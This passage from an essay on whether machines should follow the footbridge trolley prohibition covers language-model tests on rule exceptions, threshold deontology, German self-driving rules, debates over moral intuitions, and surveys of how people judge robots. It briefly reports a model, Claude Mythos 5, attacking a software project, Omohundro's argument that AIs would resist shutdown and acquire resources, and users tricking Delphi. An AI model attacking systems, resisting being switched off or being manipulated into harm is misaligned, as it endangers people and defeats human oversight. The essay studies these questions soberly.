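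The difficulty then becomes knowing when to stop trusting the rule. Under the theory, an agent should think harder when the expected improvement is worth the effort. A published reply, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), objects that computing capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use.

### Language models and exceptions

Jin and colleagues turned the queue, neighbour and swimming-pool stories into a test of 148 stories, in which a language model has to predict whether most people would allow the exception. They also wrote a series of questions about the rule's purpose, whether the act would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose, which OpenAI's InstructGPT answered before giving its verdict. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed exceptions and false ones.

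| Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 49 | 49% |
| Always "no" | 46 | 61% |
| InstructGPT | 54 | 64% |
| Delphi++ (an extended Delphi) | 58 | 62% |
| InstructGPT with the questions | 64 | 66% |

The questions helped, but InstructGPT was only five points more accurate than a program that never allows an exception, and in the stories about the neighbour's property it was barely more accurate. Without the questions, nearly all of its mistakes came from sticking to the rule, and 79% of its explanations quoted the rule without mentioning what was unusual about the case. It even upheld the ban on cannonballing on a day with no art class to disturb. It did worse than chance when asked directly about a rule's purpose.

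Those results are for 2022 models, and later models do far better at a similar task. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, on 240 stories about AI agents. In one, an agent needs a protected file and can't reach the colleague who owns it. In the 120 easy stories, breaking the rule does a lot of harm and benefits only the rule-breaker, while in the 120 hard ones it does little harm and benefits everyone involved.

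Models told to apply simple rules did well on the easy stories and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text, which takes time and money. Models told to choose between the two methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake kept most of the accuracy at a lower cost.

The near-perfect score shows that models can carry out the procedure, but not whether people would want an agent to open the file. Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, based on whether breaking the rule would benefit everyone. In the negotiation prompt, they told the models to use the same standard and ignore prior assumptions about rights. The test also contains no case like Footbridge, in which one person loses everything so that others may gain.

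### How many lives are enough

The exception for a million deaths fits what philosophers call threshold deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but stop being wrong when they would prevent enough harm. The legal philosopher Michael Moore compares the prohibition to a dam, which holds back the water until it rises high enough to spill over.

A program that permits pushing the man when enough lives are at stake needs an exact threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives. Pushing him to save 1,000 people is then wrong, and pushing him to save 1,001 is permitted, though one more person doesn't seem enough to make that difference. Larry Alexander pressed this objection in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) and added a stranger one. If exactly 1,000 people are in danger, someone could put one more person in danger and then be allowed to push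 the man to save them all.

The charge that thresholds make no sense has two fair answers. The word "bald" has no exact boundary either, and some people are still bald. The law also picks exact numbers, such as a voting age of 18, because it needs a line somewhere, even though no particular line is special. These answers are less reassuring when the life of the man on the bridge depends on where someone drew the line.

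The problem remains if the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that killing takes more to justify than breaking a promise, because each wrong still has a threshold. Ross's weights have the same problem. If harming the man counts as much as losing 1,000 other lives, the threshold is again 1,000. The made-up values used earlier to illustrate Cushman's theory also produce a threshold, between nine and ten people. A machine also has to estimate how many people are in danger. If its count of a crowd can be wrong by 50, its verdict near the threshold will depend on the error.

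A rule that allows no exceptions avoids the need to choose a number. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to this in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard. It held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects, however many people on the ground shooting the plane down might save.

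### The German rules for self-driving cars

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. According to the eighth, genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, can't be clearly standardised, or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question, because they depend on the actual situation and on the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it.

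The commission's reasoning depends on when someone makes the judgement. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully in Germany, but a court can later consider the panic, the fog and the half-second available, and may decide that the driver was not to blame. A programmer has to decide in advance, calmly and for every car, so the driver's excuse doesn't apply. This is a stronger argument than the unpredictability of traffic, which a car has to handle anyway. But a car with no instruction for dilemmas will still hit somebody, so the argument doesn't settle what the programmer should do.

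The ninth rule is more definite. It forbids choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex, or offsetting one victim against another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted only part of this. A car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm, and must put human life above everything else. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law leaves out the statement that dilemmas resist programming and the ban on offsetting victims against one another. A driverless car in Germany may not choose to hit an old man rather than a young one because of his age, but the law leaves open whether it may swerve towards one person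 to avoid five.

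## Whether a machine should follow the rule

Knowing how to code a prohibition doesn't settle whether a machine should have it. If the human refusal to push the man is only a quirk of psychology, a machine that copied it would let five people die when it could have saved them by killing one.

### The case for ignoring the reaction

Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argue that the reaction to Footbridge should carry no weight. Singer asked why it should matter that someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago, such as pushing, rather than in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago. He thought it didn't matter at all. With Greene's later findings about personal force, the argument runs like this:

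1. People's objection to pushing the man responds to personal force.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference.
3. So the objection responds to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So the objection is no evidence that pushing him is wrong.

The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that Greene and Singer's argument depends entirely on the claim that force is morally irrelevant. If force is irrelevant, a judgement that depends on it is suspect whether it comes from emotion or from calm reasoning. Greene and Singer had also appealed to brain scans and to the evolution of the reaction, but Berker pointed out that the argument is just as strong without them. The appeal to evolution would not favour their side anyway, because the intuition that one should save more lives presumably has an evolutionary history too.

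Greene (2010), in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, agrees that the argument needs a moral premise that no experiment can supply, but denies that this makes the experiments useless. For example, research on capital trials has found that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions. To conclude that some of those decisions are unfair, we also need the premise that race should be irrelevant, but the research still matters. Greene also grants that his argument doesn't need neuroscience in particular.

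Berker is right about the brain scans, but Greene is right about the surveys, since nobody could have known by reflection alone that approval nearly doubles when a switch and a trapdoor replace the push. That finding, however, supports a weaker conclusion than step 4. If personal force is irrelevant, Footbridge and Trapdoor deserve the same verdict, but the argument doesn't establish which. More than a third of people withheld approval even in Trapdoor, where there was no personal force to mislead them, and the argument gives no reason to dismiss their objection. Greene himself concludes only that such judgements are "at least somewhat unreliable".

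Greene also claims that people should trust judgements based on consequences more than judgements based on prohibitions. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, separate this from his claim about force. Greene's reason is that people who judge by consequences consciously count the deaths and ignore everything else, so personal force can't sway them. In a 2008 experiment by his group, a distracting task slowed down judgements in favour of the sacrifice but not judgements against it, as one would expect if counting takes deliberate thought. However, the task didn't make judgements in favour any less common.

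Even if Greene is right about how people count, a critic of utilitarianism will say that the man on the bridge is a separate person, and that the five people's survival doesn't compensate him for his death. The two sides already disagreed about whether it is a mistake to ignore this before anyone ran an experiment. The legal scholar Dorf adds in *The Fat Man in the Mirror* that if the refusal to push is merely an evolved rule of thumb that misfires, the feeling that one ought to save the greater number could be one as well.

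### Whether using someone is wrong in itself

Force matters mainly when the harm is a means, so step 1 is too simple. In one of Kamm's cases, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in a trolley's path. You can push the turntable round to move them out of the way, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks you may do this. Your own muscles drive the thing that hits him, but his death is a side effect.

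Berker used the turntable against Greene's original account, on which people recoil from any act that starts a new threat and seriously injures a particular person. Greene has since replaced that account with one that combines force with harm as a means, which can easily explain the turntable case. But the new account makes the argument harder to complete, because almost everyone agrees that force alone is irrelevant, while many people think it matters a great deal whether someone uses another person.

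Greene advises his opponents not to rely on the distinction between means and side effects. He thinks people notice it only because of how the brain represents actions, which is the idea behind his plan monitor. That may be true, but a distinction people notice by accident can still be important, so someone has to examine the distinction itself to decide whether it matters.

Kamm thinks a principle that fits our verdicts also has to express some plausible idea about persons, and she proposes inviolability. If morality allowed killing one person to save five, everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may use in this way. If morality forbids it, the five may die, but they keep their status as people whom nobody may use. On this view, someone who refuses to push the man isn't treating him as more valuable than the five. This defence doesn't depend on what triggers our feelings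 about pushing, and would be just as good if we had none.

Consequentialists can answer that people also have standing as beings whom others must save when they can, and that a ban on pushing lowers that standing for everybody. Kamm's defence therefore won't persuade them, but an engineer can use it to decide which version of the rule is worth defending. It supports a rule like the coded version of McMahan's, which treats Footbridge and Trapdoor alike, but not one that scores an act worse because the agent used muscular force.

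### A lesson about method

*Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (Königs 2022) describes the trolley problem as a paradox. Sacrificing one person for five seems permissible in Switch but impermissible in Footbridge, and there seems to be no morally relevant difference between the cases. These three judgments can't all be true. The paradox can be solved optimistically, by finding a relevant difference, or pessimistically, by accepting that there is none and no longer trusting the verdicts on the two cases.

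Königs is pessimistic, partly because philosophers have searched for the difference for more than forty years without agreeing on one. Another reason is the Trapdoor case, in which the man is dropped rather than pushed. A principle that fitted all our reactions would have to explain why pushing him is worse, and Königs can't see how such a principle could be morally plausible.

An optimistic solution would have helped the designers of self-driving cars. They couldn't have copied verdicts from trolley cases, because real crashes involve risk, other drivers' reactions and danger to the car's passengers. But a principle that held for trolleys would probably matter on the road too. For example, if intending harm is worse than foreseeing it, that difference is unlikely to become irrelevant when outcomes are uncertain.

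Königs thinks that, without such a principle, designers can learn from the trolley problem how to reason but not what cars should do. In his view, they shouldn't rely on their reactions to particular imagined crashes, because these resemble the reactions to trolley cases that have proved confused. For the same reason, he doubts that we can learn how cars ought to behave from the Moral Machine's millions of answers about car crashes. He thinks designers should start from more general judgements, such as that killing is worse than injuring, or that people in cars shouldn't shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians. He also finds it plausible that hitting someone who has run a red light is more acceptable than hitting someone who has obeyed the rules.

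Königs considers the objection that general judgements may just be summaries of reactions to cases, so the confusion would carry over to them. He replies that trolley-like cases make up a tiny share of the cases anyone has learned from. He also doubts that more realistic stories would produce better reactions, because realism adds risk and strategy, which people handle badly.

Königs's method still leaves room for a prohibition. "Don't use people as obstacles" is a general judgement that someone can believe without having heard of the footbridge. Königs lists the doctrine of double effect as still disputed among ethicists rather than refuted. He also grants that the pessimistic solution doesn't settle when it is permissible to sacrifice one person for others. An engineer who follows his advice can no longer use the reaction to Footbridge as evidence for the rule, but this doesn't count as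 evidence against it.

### When the agent may be wrong about the facts

A rule against pushing can be worth having even if pushing would be right in the story, where the man's body is certain to stop the trolley. Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the "Trolley Problem"* (2016) quotes the psychologist Christopher Bauman and colleagues, who observed that people often scoff at the idea that it would. It also describes a 2014 experiment by Katherine Kortenkamp and Colleen Moore, in which people were less willing to approve of killing one person to save five when the outcome was uncertain.

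Such doubts explain little of the usual reaction. When Greene and his colleagues took account of what people thought would really happen, the gap between Switch and Footbridge shrank by only about 10%. The doubts could still be a good reason for the rule, even if they aren't why people refuse.

Suppose *q* is the probability that the five will die if nobody acts, and *p* is the probability that the man's body would stop the trolley. The man himself is sure to die if someone pushes him. Then

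average deaths without the push = 5q

average deaths with the push = 1 + 5q(1 − p)

Pushing saves lives on average only if 5*pq* is greater than 1. In the story, *p* and *q* are both 1, so 5*pq* is 5 and the condition holds. If they are both 0.4, then 5*pq* is 0.8, and pushing kills more people than it saves on average.

The same calculation applies to Switch, with *p* as the probability that the trolley takes the side track. A working switch turns a trolley almost every time, so *p* is close to 1, and the act saves lives on average whenever *q* is above 0.2. Doubt about the facts therefore counts more heavily against Footbridge, but only because switches divert trolleys more reliably than bodies stop them, not because the agent uses the man. An agent who knew that the man's body would stop the trolley could not appeal to this difference.

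False alarms give a better reason for an outright ban. Suppose a robot meets one genuine Footbridge case in every million situations and always recognises it, but also mistakes one ordinary situation in 100,000 for such a case. In a million situations, it will push about 11 people. One push kills one person and saves five, a net gain of four lives, while the other ten each kill somebody for nothing. If the robot never pushed anyone, six fewer people would die. The numbers are invented, but real footbridge cases are so rare that even a very low rate of mistakes could kill more people than the correct pushes save.

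Dorf reads Sunstein's review of a book about the trolley problem as suggesting that the best rule against pushing people off bridges may have an exception for pushes that prevent a greater harm. But the robot would apply this exception whenever it predicted that a push would prevent a greater harm, including in the ten cases where it was wrong.

The argument weakens as machines get better at perceiving and predicting. If the robot made a tenth as many mistakes, then for each genuine case it would push one person needlessly, and allowing it to push would save three lives on balance. Someone who defends the ban only on these grounds should be ready to drop it once the error rate is low enough.

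### Minds that can't trust their own reasoning

People can also be wrong because of what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that this is why humans need prohibitions that override their own calculations. He thinks evolution has shaped humans to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. A person with this bias can't detect it by looking inward, because the self-serving conclusion looks true to them.

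His remedy is a rule that seems to contradict itself: for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power, even when doing so would be good for the tribe. He proposes the same kind of rule for murder. He thinks people should follow such rules because judging each case for themselves leads to worse results, not because the rules are true in themselves.

Yudkowsky then imagines a philosopher who asks about the push and stipulates that the murder will certainly save five lives. A person might reply that no human brain can be entitled to that certainty, so the question applies only to some other kind of mind. The person might add that in a society of AIs that power couldn't corrupt, it would be right to kill the one. Yudkowsky regards this reply as a dodge, since the world does force such choices on people. Every legal system, for instance, in effect accepts that it will imprison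 some innocent people in order to catch the guilty.

But he accepts what the reply implies about machines. He wouldn't take it as a warning sign if a well-designed AI judged that it should push the man, though he would expect a very intelligent one to find a better option. He argues that the tendency of power to corrupt is a particular biological adaptation and would not arise in an AI on its own.

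However, the argument applies to an AI that is well designed and well calibrated, and an engineer has to decide what to do about a machine that may be neither. Developers train a language model on human writing, which is full of rationalization, and reward it for results, rather than writing its dispositions line by line. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked a software project although it often called such attacks harmful when asked. This is a reason not to rely on a machine's moral reasoning to restrain it, even though it isn't a case of corruption by power.

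An AI might also seek power without inheriting a desire for it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published the same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. Such a system could harm people in pursuit of its goal even if its reasoning were unbiased.

Dishonest people are also a problem. If a robot will push a man whenever this saves five lives, someone who wants him dead only has to convince the robot that there are five people on the track. Delphi's users fooled it in much the same way. This trick wouldn't work on a robot that never uses people as obstacles, even if the robot believed the story.

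Yudkowsky adds that a single AI among humans raises further considerations, such as whether people will follow its example. Someone who sees a robot kill one person for the greater good may conclude that humans are allowed to do the same, and it is human judgement that he distrusts.

His reasoning implies that the right rule for a machine depends on the mistakes it tends to make, which defenders of the ban may not welcome. He imagines minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate the harm that their self-interested acts do to others. They would need a rule telling them to go ahead even when it seems wrong, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen. Many of the language models that Lee and colleagues tested leaned towards doing nothing, whatever the result. A ban on pushing would not correct that, and a rule that makes such a model act in Rescue Push may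 be more urgent.

### What people expect of a robot

Kahneman's prediction that nobody would live with a system that condoned the push is also an argument for the ban, whether or not the refusal is justified. Researchers can test whether his prediction holds for machines.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports the first experiments that compared judgements of humans and robots in such a dilemma. A train with four miners aboard has lost its brakes and is about to hit a wall. A repairman, or in another version an advanced repair robot, can divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill a miner who can't hear it coming. Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner.

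In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle then rewrote the story to make clear that hitting the lone miner is what slows the train. The table gives, for each version, the share of people who thought the agent's choice was morally wrong.

| Version | Agent | Wrong to divert the train | Wrong not to divert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Human | 49% | 15% |
| Original | Robot | 13% | 30% |
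| Death clearly a means | Human and robot combined | 36% | 16% |

In the original version, people condemned the man more for acting and the robot more for failing to act. When the death was clearly a means, people judged the robot and the man by the same standard. Someone who wanted a machine to respect the prohibition would hope for this result. But Scheutz and Malle warn that the original story was ambiguous about whether the death was a means, and that the new one also mentioned saving lives more, which could have affected the answers.

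The blame ratings show a milder pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the man in the original story 60 for diverting the train and 12 for leaving it alone, while they gave the robot 40 and 29. They still blamed the robot somewhat more for killing one miner than for letting four die, but the difference was much smaller than for the man.

These judgements also depend on whether people judge the human or the robot first. In the second version, 14% of those who judged the human first thought he was wrong to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle speculate that people expect a machine to stand by and, after thinking about one, expect a human to do better.

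Later work has confirmed the difference in how people judge humans and robots, but narrowed it. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, added drawings to the mine story and found the difference only for a robot that looked mechanical. People judged a human-shaped robot much as they judged a man. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, report similar patterns of blame in the United States and Japan.

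The agent in the mine throws a switch, so these experiments don't show how people would react to a robot that shoved someone. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes research by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues that compared the two standard dilemmas. In Footbridge, people judged pushing the man to be worse than doing nothing, and it made no difference whether a human or an AI did it. This result is the most direct support for Kahneman's prediction as applied to machines.

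People also do not judge robots only by how many lives they save. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a set of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, reports that people thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim of an accident than of one that saved the two people who had caused it. Doing nothing was not an option in the rescue.

Refusing to push can also earn trust. In five studies published in 2016, the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found that people preferred partners who rejected sacrifices like the one in Footbridge, rated them as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them more in games played for money. This is understandable, since you would have to be wary of a partner who would push you off a bridge for a good enough reason. Those studies were about human partners, but in later experiments on moral advice, people also trusted AI advisers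 less when they gave utilitarian advice, even though people expected an AI to give it.

This evidence concerns what people will accept, and their distrust of a machine may be mistaken. It still matters to an engineer, because people who don't trust a robot won't let it work near them. Many would rather machines made no moral decisions. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies that found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war, and they trace it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. A fixed prohibition partly addresses that worry, because humans choose the rule in advance and the robot only has to recognise when it applies.
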